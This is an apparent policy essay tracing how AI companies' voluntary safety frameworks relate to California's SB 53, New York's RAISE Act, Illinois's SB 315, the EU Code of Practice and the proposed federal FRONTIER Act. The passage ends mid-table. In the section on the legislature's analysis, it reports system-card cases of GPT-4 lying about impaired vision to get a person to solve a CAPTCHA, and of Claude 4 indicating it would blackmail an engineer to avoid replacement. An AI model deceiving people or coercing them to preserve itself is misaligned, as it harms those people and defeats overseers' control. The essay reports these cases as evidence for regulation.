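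Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to belong to the programme. After it began, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. However, that check can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. King and Lenox concluded that the programme probably had not made its members improve faster, and were cautious about claiming that it had made them worse.

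The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same years. A legislator who saw only that total could easily have credited Responsible Care with progress that its members had not led. King and Lenox call this kind of risk a "smoke screen", in which outsiders find it harder to tell careful firms from careless ones because every company follows the same code. They also suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing public attention to companies that had not joined.

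Later studies gave mixed results. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted statistically for the fact that companies choose whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same economists found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every hundred plants, a fall of 69%, though a different method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents.

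The same programme did better on accidents than on pollution, perhaps because an explosion damages a company's own plant, while much of the harm from toxic emissions falls on other people. If so, an unverified AI framework should work best against dangers that also threaten the company, such as theft of its models, and worst against harm to outsiders.

Outside checks did not produce a clear improvement either. Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compared facilities inside and outside the programme between 1995 and 2010 and found that the requirement had no statistically significant effect on accidents. An auditor can confirm that a company follows a code even if the code itself is poor.

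King and Lenox contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body whose members run American nuclear plants. One scholar credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than the programme, they competed less with each other, and it could turn to a federal regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. This example complicates both sides' arguments in the AI debate, because the voluntary body worked alongside a powerful regulator and did not replace it.

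The comparison with AI is imperfect. Chemical plants release measurable amounts of pollution every year, and federal law required companies to report them. AI frameworks mostly concern catastrophes that have not happened, so there is no yearly figure to show whether a safeguard works. King and Lenox note that their study would have been almost impossible in many industries, and AI is harder to study than most.

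AI companies are easier to check than chemical companies in some ways. There are few of them, and each writes its own framework instead of signing a common code, so outsiders can compare their promises and King and Lenox's smoke screen should hide less. Researchers can also test a released model themselves, whereas people living near a chemical plant cannot test its valves. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* said that the companies' agreement at Bletchley to let governments test models before release could ease the concern that companies would assess themselves out of public view. Such testing does little about models used only inside a company unless the company gives access to those too.

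Responsible Care had no penalties, whereas California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. The chemical precedent therefore fits the AI frameworks of 2023 to 2025 better than those of 2026. These studies also provide no direct evidence on whether Responsible Care kept a law from passing, because they all measured how companies behaved.

### Whether there was a strong law to forestall

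Defenders of disclosure can reply that voluntary frameworks did not displace regulation, because no strong AI law was close to passing. In the worked example, a campaign with only a 20% chance of success has an expected gain of 20 and would not start even if companies did nothing, so even a modest voluntary measure is an improvement.

Lyon, one of the economists behind the forestalling model, described this situation in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000). The paper studied schemes in which a government offers firms publicity and modest technical help for meeting environmental goals. It showed that these schemes may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has already made environmental taxes infeasible, whereas earlier work had treated them as a cheap way to prevent regulation. Weak voluntary measures and weak law would then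 occur together because both result from the same opposition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* gives a similar account of AI, in which companies began writing frameworks because comprehensive regulation had not caught up with the technology.

The reply fits the British summit and American federal policy in 2023 fairly well. Most of the major American AI companies signed a non-binding agreement on government testing at Bletchley. That November, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* described the industry as regulated so far "gently, and on its own terms", though many people in the industry disagreed. Karnofsky's later judgement that no legislature has come close to requiring a pause also supports the reply on the most ambitious proposals, such as Miotti and Wasil's cap on computing power. But Karnofsky works for a company that such a cap would bind.

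This argument fits California and Europe badly, because strong laws were within reach in both while the first frameworks were in circulation. Only Governor Newsom's veto stopped SB 1047 in 2024, and the European Union adopted its AI Act the same year.

Those cases do not show that the frameworks held regulation back, either. Anthropic's policy had been public for almost a year when California's legislators voted for SB 1047, and Senator Wiener used companies' safety promises as an argument for the bill. To argue that the frameworks led to the veto, critics would need evidence that Newsom rejected the bill partly because he thought voluntary commitments were enough. The European Union wrote safety frameworks into the Code of Practice that accompanies its law, so the voluntary practice became a way to comply with regulation.

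Governments' endorsements of the frameworks may have mattered more than any single bill. Control AI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* claims that its campaign kept the Bletchley communiqué from endorsing scaling policies, and that the British prime minister refused to use the term when asked. This is the group's account of its own success. If it is right, the success was short-lived, because sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit six months later to publish similar frameworks. A minister's letter or a legislator's notes from that period, recording a decision to drop a planned duty because of the Seoul promises, would be direct evidence that the promises forestalled regulation. The frameworks could also have reassured officials enough that they never drafted a bill, leaving no vote or veto to examine.

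## Where the content of the frontier AI laws came from

In *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta argue that the frontier AI laws and the companies' safety documents evolved together. On their account, largely the same experts, companies and campaign groups worked on all the texts between autumn 2023 and 2025, in "parallel cross-pollinating processes". This overlap can explain why a company's safety framework and a state law resemble each other.

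Two researchers are the main examples of people involved in both the European and Californian efforts. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, vocally supported SB 1047. Shortly after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, Bengio began chairing the working group on technical risk mitigation for the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned after the veto. Caroli and Mehta add that largely the same companies gave regulators their views on each text and that state legislators coordinated their efforts. Many of the same civil society groups took part in both Europe and the United States, and some shared philanthropic funders.

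Bengio also led an international scientific report on AI safety that Bommasani helped write. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of AI's abilities and risks on that report and lists Bengio among the reviewers of its draft. EU drafters and California legislators could therefore have picked up the same idea from Bengio and Bommasani without reading any company's framework.

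This overlap shows who took part, but not who carried which clause from one text to another. Companies belonged to the same network, so they may also have supplied some of the content. CSIS also has a recommendation to support, that Congress build a federal law on the state ones, and it assures the US government that the state laws were not imported from Europe. Caroli now advises a political group in the European Parliament.

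### Executive Order 14110 and the compute threshold

The clearest shared source is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked. CSIS calls it the first internationally influential document on frontier AI governance and says most state bills still take their compute threshold (the amount of training computation above which a law covers a model) from the order.

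The order set reporting duties for models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". SB 53 uses exactly those words to define a frontier model. The bill probably took them from the order, since the matching passage is long and the order came almost two years before the bill passed. Companies had little reason to invent such a test, because a company writing a policy for its own models does not have to decide which other companies the policy covers.

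CSIS says that the order's threshold was also a benchmark for negotiators of the EU's AI Act, who were working on their rules for frontier models at about the same time. They may have taken the idea of counting operations from the order, but they set their threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one. Among the models for which the research institute Epoch AI had estimates in May 2026, CSIS counts three above the American threshold and about fifteen that exceeded only the European one.

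Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy a month before the executive order, and policies of that kind became the model for the Seoul commitments in 2024. The frontier AI laws probably took their scope from the order, but it is much less likely to be the source of the duties they impose.

### What nine texts have in common

CSIS compared nine texts. Six are state bills: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others are the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal Anthropic published in July 2025. CSIS chose Anthropic's proposal over other company documents because Anthropic wrote it for legislators while they were debating the main state bills.

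Under all nine texts, developers should adopt a safety framework, assess and reduce risks, and publish the framework, often with redactions. All but Anthropic's also include measures to protect the model from theft or tampering.

The texts agree much less on scope. SB 1047 would have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power, but SB 53, the later California law, does not. The EU's Code covers dangers to society that the American bills leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. SB 53 was the first of the state bills to include the risk of losing control of a model, and Illinois, New York and Massachusetts followed.

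The laws agree on duties and differ on scope, as one would expect if company practice had supplied part of their content. By 2025 a dozen companies were publishing frameworks, so legislators had examples of those duties. There was no comparable example of how to decide which companies, models and harms a law should cover. But the laws may also agree because they drew on the same expert advice. The experts who advised governments had been recommending risk assessment and published plans since 2023.

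### Tracing six elements

Dates and wording can help narrow down where a law's content came from by showing where it appeared first, but they cannot show that the law would have failed without what it borrowed. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and Newsom wrote in his veto message that "Safety protocols must be adopted". There was therefore support for some law a year before SB 53, regardless of what its drafters later read.

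The table below gives early examples of six elements of the laws, though older examples may exist. The wording of SB 53 comes from the clause-by-clause analysis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and most of the New York and European entries rely on CSIS.

| Element | Early company document | Early government text | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act |
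|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | California's SB 294, announced days earlier, on "responsible scaling" | "Frontier AI framework" that covers "industry-consensus best practices" | Nearly the same list, including best practices | Safety framework |
| Capability thresholds | The same Anthropic policy | British guidance on "responsible capability scaling", autumn 2023 | "Thresholds", which may be "multiple-tiered" | As in California | "Tiers" of risk based on capabilities |
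| Report on each model | Model cards, 2018; OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, March 2023 | White House voluntary commitments, 2023 | "Transparency report", which may form part of "a system card or model card" | As in California | Disclosures on risk, mainly to authorities and firms that build on the model |
| Compute threshold | No clear company source | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26, in the order's words | 10^26 | 10^25 |
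| Incident reporting | No clear company source | SB 1047 and the EU AI Act, both 2024 | "Critical safety incident", 15 days | 72 hours | "Serious incident", 2 to 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | No clear company source | US Whistleblower Protection Act, 1989; for AI, SB 1047 in 2024 | Covers reports of a "specific and substantial danger" | None in the final text | Examples of a "healthy risk culture", on top of an EU directive |

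Of the laws' requirements, the report on each model can most plausibly be traced to companies. They were already writing system cards before any of these laws existed, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act both name system cards as an acceptable form of the report. California apparently took the name "transparency report" from agreements that governments had negotiated. Bommasani and colleagues use the term for the public reports that companies promised in voluntary commitments to the Biden administration and the G7 group of large economies.

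The framework and its thresholds are harder to trace to one source, because nonprofit researchers, Anthropic and governments were all using the idea by autumn 2023. The name in the final law doesn't identify the source either, because "frontier AI" and "framework" were both in general use by the time Meta published its "Frontier AI Framework" in February 2025. SB 53 uses the same three words, but nobody appears to claim that Meta inspired the bill.

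Incident reporting and whistleblower protection came from older regulation. Bommasani and colleagues modelled incident reporting on systems for aircraft accidents, vaccine side effects and cyberattacks. They based their discussion of whistleblowers on the federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents matches the longest deadline in the EU's Code of Practice. The Assembly committee lists the EU AI Act among the bill's inspirations, but not for this clause.

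The New York and Illinois laws add little independent evidence of companies' influence. New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's SB 53 took its final form, but the amended version follows SB 53. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved quickly towards a text that had already survived industry opposition. If so, a clause that California took from a company would appear in all three laws because the other two states followed California.

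Similarities between a company's framework and a law don't show that legislators copied the company, as one idea outside the table illustrates. Bommasani and colleagues advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. The Assembly committee presents SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk as a response to that advice. The definition excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. OpenAI's framework applies similar logic when it compares a model's help to novices with that of the tools available in 2021. However, the documented source of the idea in SB 53 is the governor's working group, which cites a federal agency's report for it.

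### What California's advisers took from companies

The working group's report is the best place to look for explicit use of company documents, because the group cited its sources. Bommasani and colleagues received more than 60 comments on their March 2025 draft before issuing the final version on 17 June.

The state's advisers used company documents mainly as evidence that AI was becoming more dangerous. In February 2025, OpenAI had rated one of its systems "medium" risk for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomy, and in April it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Each company was rating its models on a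 scale it had designed. To repeat these statements, the advisers had to adopt the companies' way of measuring danger, at least for that part of their argument.

The group also considered company frameworks as a possible basis for law. In discussing how a law should determine which companies to cover, it wrote that "industry-led safety frameworks" might "offer a pathway for industry consensus" on which risks to track and how to measure them. It wanted outside auditors to make the results comparable between companies. This is the most direct evidence that company frameworks influenced the advice behind SB 53. But SB 53 did not adopt this suggestion. It defines the companies it covers by computing power and revenue, and lets each developer set its own capability thresholds.

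Much of the report concerns information that companies had not disclosed voluntarily. The group relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani had helped to create and which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures to reduce them, and 15% for the effects of models after release. The group concluded that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency.

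The group also thought that better disclosure by companies would not be enough, because developers alone could not fully understand the risks of their models. Outside researchers could help, but companies' terms of service often forbade safety research on their products, so the group recommended legal protection for people who do it. It compared the AI industry with the tobacco and oil industries, where companies had understood the dangers of their products but publicly cast doubt on those dangers. Some commenters on the draft thought this unfair, since AI companies publish safety reports and frameworks voluntarily. The group replied in the final text that it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives, and that it was not yet clear whether their public promises came with real accountability.

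The final report lists the group's main revisions between March and June, so readers can check whether companies' test results changed the experts' advice. The group added several paragraphs of new evidence about risk, where much of the company reporting appears. It also strengthened its criticism of compute thresholds, narrowed its advice on incident reporting, and gave more attention to models that companies use internally. It attributed the revisions to comments, further review and the pace of the field, and did not name a company's result as the reason for any changed recommendation. The disclosures made the group's case for action more urgent, but there is no sign that they changed its recommendations.

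The report clearly reached the governor's office. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes Newsom's signing statement, in which he called the law a blueprint and spoke of "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". The working group had similarly hoped California would provide "a blueprint for well-balanced policies beyond its borders".

### What the legislature's analysis credits

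In an analysis prepared for legislators before a hearing on 11 September 2025, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the working group's recommendations. In a passage on the bill's scope, they listed SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the working group's report as its inspirations. They did not list company frameworks, which appear in the analysis only in a letter of support from Anthropic that the staff reproduced.

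This seems to conflict with the statement from Senator Wiener's office, made in the same month, that the bill codifies companies' voluntary commitments. Wiener was addressing the governor, while the staff were explaining the bill to legislators. Both accounts could be accurate, since the working group had itself pointed to the frameworks. An idea can reach a bill through an adviser's report without anyone crediting the company that first used it.

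The staff used system cards as evidence of danger. From OpenAI's card for GPT-4, they cited the case of a model that tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website, and claimed to have impaired vision when asked whether it was a robot. From Anthropic's card for Claude 4, they cited a test in which the model indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. They also wrote that cards "vary widely in detail and depth", and that this can give the false impression that some models are safer than others. This weakness in voluntary disclosure is an argument for a legal requirement. The bill only partly addresses it, because it lists the topics a report must cover but sets no standard for how thoroughly a company must cover them.

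SB 53 also departs from the working group's advice by using a developer's revenue to decide whether most of its duties apply. Bommasani and colleagues had called thresholds based on company size "generally undesirable" because a small firm can build a dangerous model, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Business groups that opposed the bill unless it was amended quoted the working group on this point. The revenue test must have come from somewhere else, and Anthropic is one possible source.

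### Anthropic's proposal to legislators

On 7 July 2025, three weeks after the working group reported, Anthropic offered legislators a design for a transparency law in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). It would have required the largest developers to publish a "Secure Development Framework", certify that they were following it, and publish a system card with each model. Anthropic called the framework "akin to" its own Responsible Scaling Policy and its main competitors' policies.

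Two details of Anthropic's proposal closely resemble SB 53. Anthropic suggested exempting smaller companies and gave annual revenue "on the order of $100 million" as an example threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 set its revenue threshold at $100 million, which amendments later raised to $500 million. Anthropic also wanted to make it illegal for a company to lie about following its own framework, and SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework.

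These two clauses are more likely to have been borrowed from a company than the general idea of a framework, because they are more specific and the working group had not recommended either of them. The evidence for borrowing is still weak. The $100 million figure is a round number, and SB 1047 had already used it as a minimum training cost. The bill's dated versions would show whether either clause was in it before 7 July. If the clauses came first, Anthropic may have been describing a bill it already knew about.

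Other parts of SB 53 cannot have come from Anthropic's proposal. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect model weights, but CSIS found no security measures in the proposal and called the omission surprising, given how valuable a model's weights are to the company that trained it. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe their risk thresholds. CSIS noted that rules on risk thresholds, record keeping and incident reporting, which most of the legislation contains, are not necessarily part of the proposal. The July post lists weapons of mass destruction and misaligned autonomous models as risks that a framework must cover, but not cyberattacks, which SB 53 covers.

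Anthropic's own policy already included capability thresholds and security standards, so a law copied from it would have been more demanding than one copied from the company's proposal to legislators. Anthropic said it had deliberately avoided being "heavily prescriptive" because testing methods go out of date within months. On thresholds and security, SB 53 is closer to what companies were already doing than to what Anthropic proposed.

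### Drafting the EU's Code

Because the technology was so new, European legislators worded the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models broadly and left more of the detail to a later Code of Practice. Companies and civil society groups sent comments to the experts who drafted its specific measures.

Outside evaluation was one of the main disputes. The Act allows a company to evaluate its own model. According to CSIS, the drafters included a commitment to use outside evaluators, and industry objected that this went beyond the Act. Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final Code keeps the commitment but exempts models similar to one already considered safe enough and companies that cannot find qualified evaluators. Company practice is an unlikely source for this commitment, since companies resisted it and an expert defended it.

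Elsewhere, the Code is close to what companies were already doing. CSIS cites a 2025 study in which researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared published company frameworks with the Code's safety measures and found a great deal of alignment. It is unclear which influenced the other, because many companies wrote or revised their frameworks after the EU had adopted the Act and while experts were drafting the Code. A company that expected to sign the Code had good reason to align its framework with it beforehand.

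Anthropic's borrowing from state law is easier to see. Its July 2025 post did not include a duty to report safety incidents to the government. California then wrote the term "critical safety incident" into SB 53, and a later Anthropic proposal for legislation calls for developers to report "Critical Safety Incidents" to the government soon after they occur.

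## Whether company practice has been a minimum or a limit for the law

A legislature can treat existing company practice as a minimum and require more, or as a limit and require nothing beyond it. One law may do both, so each duty has to be compared with company practice separately. When a legislature drops a duty that no company performs, it may have done so for that reason, or because the duty was expensive, badly drafted or unacceptable to the governor.

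### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, went well beyond what AI companies were doing. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, including copies and lightly modified versions, and required companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers were. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) report in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that critics objected to these two requirements and to new liability for harm caused by AI. Singer was a lead writer of the expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto.

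Eight of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in 2025 gave conditions under which the company would halt development. This is a weaker promise than a full shutdown, because a company can halt development on its own, while a full shutdown has to reach copies that other people are already running.

The lack of company practice may not have been decisive, because European legislators did not want a mandatory shutdown or duties on computing providers either. According to CSIS, they never considered these measures, and experts said even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes a shutdown duty.

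SB 53 was much narrower, and legislators narrowed it further to meet opponents' concerns. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes in September 2025. Legislators removed an independent audit requirement due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. They also removed the Attorney General's proposed power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. A state department will instead send recommendations to the legislature. Developers no longer had to report certain kinds of incident unless they caused actual harm. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that this makes compliance easier but may leave governments knowing less about future dangers.

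Company practice explains few of these cuts. Companies had no practice on the size of fines or the powers of an attorney general, so practice could not have determined either. Lobbying is a more direct explanation. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that the committee's staff named as a supporter.

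Of the provisions cut from SB 53, company practice may have mattered most to the removal of the outside evaluation requirement. CSIS found that the requirement was added in July 2025 and dropped from the final text, although Newsom's experts had recommended it. A large developer that used no outside evaluators can now comply by disclosing that it used none.

On one point, the law requires less public disclosure than one company soon made voluntarily. An earlier version would have required companies to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The final law instead requires them to send confidential summaries to the state. Within about a month of the signing, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models.

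The law could still require less careful companies to do more than they had been doing. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for abilities linked to dangers such as biological or cyber-terrorism. But SB 53 sets no standard for the assessments it requires companies to summarise, so a company that had published nothing could comply with a thin report.

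### New York's amendments

The RAISE Act was weakened in a similar way before it became final. CSIS reports that the first version required outside evaluation, but this met fierce opposition and was dropped from the signed text. The act also lost its whistleblower protection. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended act has no such ban, and its maximum fines are a tenth as high.

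The ban would have let a court second-guess a decision that company frameworks left to the company. Without it, the final law stayed within existing practice in that respect. The law's treatment of whistleblower protection is harder to explain by company practice. California had just enacted such protection, and CSIS describes it as highly effective and cheap.

Some changes broadened the act. The final text added the risk of a model escaping human control and lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths to 50. It also kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which SB 1047 had proposed and which data breach laws sometimes use. Companies did not commonly report AI incidents to a state within three days, so New York's reporting requirement went beyond both company practice and California law.

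Most of the other changes brought New York's text closer to SB 53. Singer and Phillips-Robins had expected SB 53 to help the RAISE Act's supporters, who could argue that New York should at least match California. Opponents could use the same law to argue that New York should not go further than California, and on most points the final text did not go further.

### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent audit every year starting in 2028, a duty that California and New York had dropped. Companies had already let outsiders test their models. By mid-2026, according to CSIS, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. These evaluations measure what a model can do, whereas the Illinois audit checks whether a company followed its own rules, so the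 auditor needs access to the company's internal records.

The closest precedent is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which from October 2024 provided for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company had followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic acknowledged that no scaling policy had yet had such a review. One company's promise falls well short of industry practice, so Illinois treated existing practice as a minimum on this point.

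Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), citing Capitol News Illinois, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in negotiations over the bill. The companies were therefore not simply overruled. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called the approach "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws create a national standard before Congress acts. A company that wants uniform rules may accept an audit in one state to get them. The companies' participation in the negotiations does not show who proposed the audit or who resisted it.

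Concern about AI had also grown since California dropped its audit clause. CSIS says the Trump administration became much more worried about AI safety after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because it could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities. Illinois legislators may have acted on the same concern. If so, growing political concern mattered more than any change in company practice.

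The table compares six duties. The entries on company practice describe what was common among leading developers before SB 53 passed.

| Duty | Company practice | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | Common | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full shutdown of a model | Not common; some promised to halt development | Yes | No | No | No |
| Customer checks by computing providers | No clear precedent | Yes | No | No | No |
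| Independent audit or evaluation | Some testing by outsiders; Anthropic promised a yearly review | Yes | Dropped | Dropped | Yes |
| Incident reports to government | No clear precedent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | No clear precedent | Yes | Yes, but not for contractors | Dropped | Yes |

### When a company's own promises become enforceable

SB 53 does not specify which tests a company must run or which results are acceptable. But Singer and Phillips-Robins explain that once a company has set out its methods, the law requires it to follow them.

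Suppose two companies each skip a biology test before releasing a model. One company's framework promises three named biology tests before every release, while the other's promises "appropriate testing". The Attorney General can prove the first company's breach by showing that it ran only two of the three tests. To prove a breach by the second company, the Attorney General would have to show that its testing was not "appropriate", a word its framework never defined. The company that made the clearer promise faces the greater risk of a fine, so its lawyers have a reason to recommend vaguer wording at the next annual review.

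The law partly counters this incentive. A framework must cover a list of topics, including thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and internal use, so a company cannot leave out a difficult subject. Critics can also compare a weakened framework with the old one, because the company must publish and justify the change. But the company does not have to publish the change in advance, so it could lower a safeguard, release a model and explain afterwards. An Illinois auditor would have the same difficulty with vague wording, because a promise of "appropriate testing" is easy to keep.

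Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models rated "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods, which it did not think this model could do. The Midas Project could not seek a fine itself because only the Attorney General can do so under SB 53.

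Anthropic reduces its legal risk by keeping separate documents for legal compliance and voluntary commitments. Its Frontier Compliance Framework describes how it complies with SB 53 and similar laws. It presents its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice, which may go beyond legal requirements or differ from them. This separation lets Anthropic set ambitious goals in the voluntary policy with less risk of a fine for missing them, and revise that policy without following the procedure that SB 53 imposes. As a result, the law may not require Anthropic to keep its most demanding promises.

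SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to statements outside the compliance document. If Anthropic knowingly claimed to be following its voluntary policy when it was not, the Attorney General could still have a case.

### The FRONTIER Act

A regulator could make vagueness less rewarding by deciding what every framework must contain. The federal FRONTIER Act would create such a regulator. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. They then split the draft by subject to send the parts to different House committees (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced on 23 July with three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

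The June federal draft started from the state laws. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes it as turning leading state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national standards. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites analysts at the law firm DLA Piper who thought the draft's rules for developers drew on those of California, New York and Illinois.

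The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would add powers that none of those laws contains. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would then review them every year. Under those requirements, a developer could no longer decide alone how much detail its framework needs.

The bill would also require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to have an annual audit of whether they followed their frameworks. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain an "independent verification organization". Its staff would have access to unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the framework and safeguards were themselves good enough.

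"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and benefits worth $5 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, so a verifier who only multiplied probability by size could find the safeguards acceptable. None of the state laws defines acceptable risk, but this definition could permit a large danger if the model were profitable or useful enough.

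Verifiers would need a government licence and would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. After a report, the developer would have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether they were adequate. The government could revoke a licence if models that the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. But the bill shields licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the licence would be the main penalty for careless work.

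The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary would need a fresh finding to renew it. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. Violating the duties on frameworks and verifiers could cost $1 million a day. A month-long violation of those duties could therefore cost $30 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million.

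The Secretary could use an emergency order to stop a model, but not to make a company fix a serious weakness that posed no immediate danger, even if a verifier had found it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this approach to verification, welcomed the bill but wanted officials to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe was imminent.

The bill offered these powers in exchange for federal pre-emption of state rules in the same areas. Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the measures it would pre-empt. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) had judged the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its broader pre-emption of state AI laws made it harmful on balance.

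Trahan revised her proposal after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her outline of 19 November would leave more protective state laws in force. It would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, close to what Fathom had asked for. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan might proceed without him. She had not yet released the full text.

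Industry groups still want one national rule. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued that inconsistent state rules would burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The frontier laws exempt smaller developers from most duties, so this argument is stronger for AI regulation in general than for these laws.

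### The White House Accord and Anthropic's draft bill

The White House has preferred voluntary measures. In June, President Trump issued an executive order inviting but not requiring companies to give the government access to models before release. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it. A legislator could cite the accord as proof that large companies can accept outside audits, though an opponent could use it to argue that no law is needed.

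In October, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill among members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to test models, publish safety plans and model reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each company and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

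The government could stop a model only to prevent a foreseeable catastrophe in the near future that would meet the state laws' thresholds for casualties and damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, DC.

| Power | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | White House Accord, September | Anthropic's draft, October |
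|---|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking | Commerce sets minimum requirements for frameworks | None | Almost none, in Bullock's reading |
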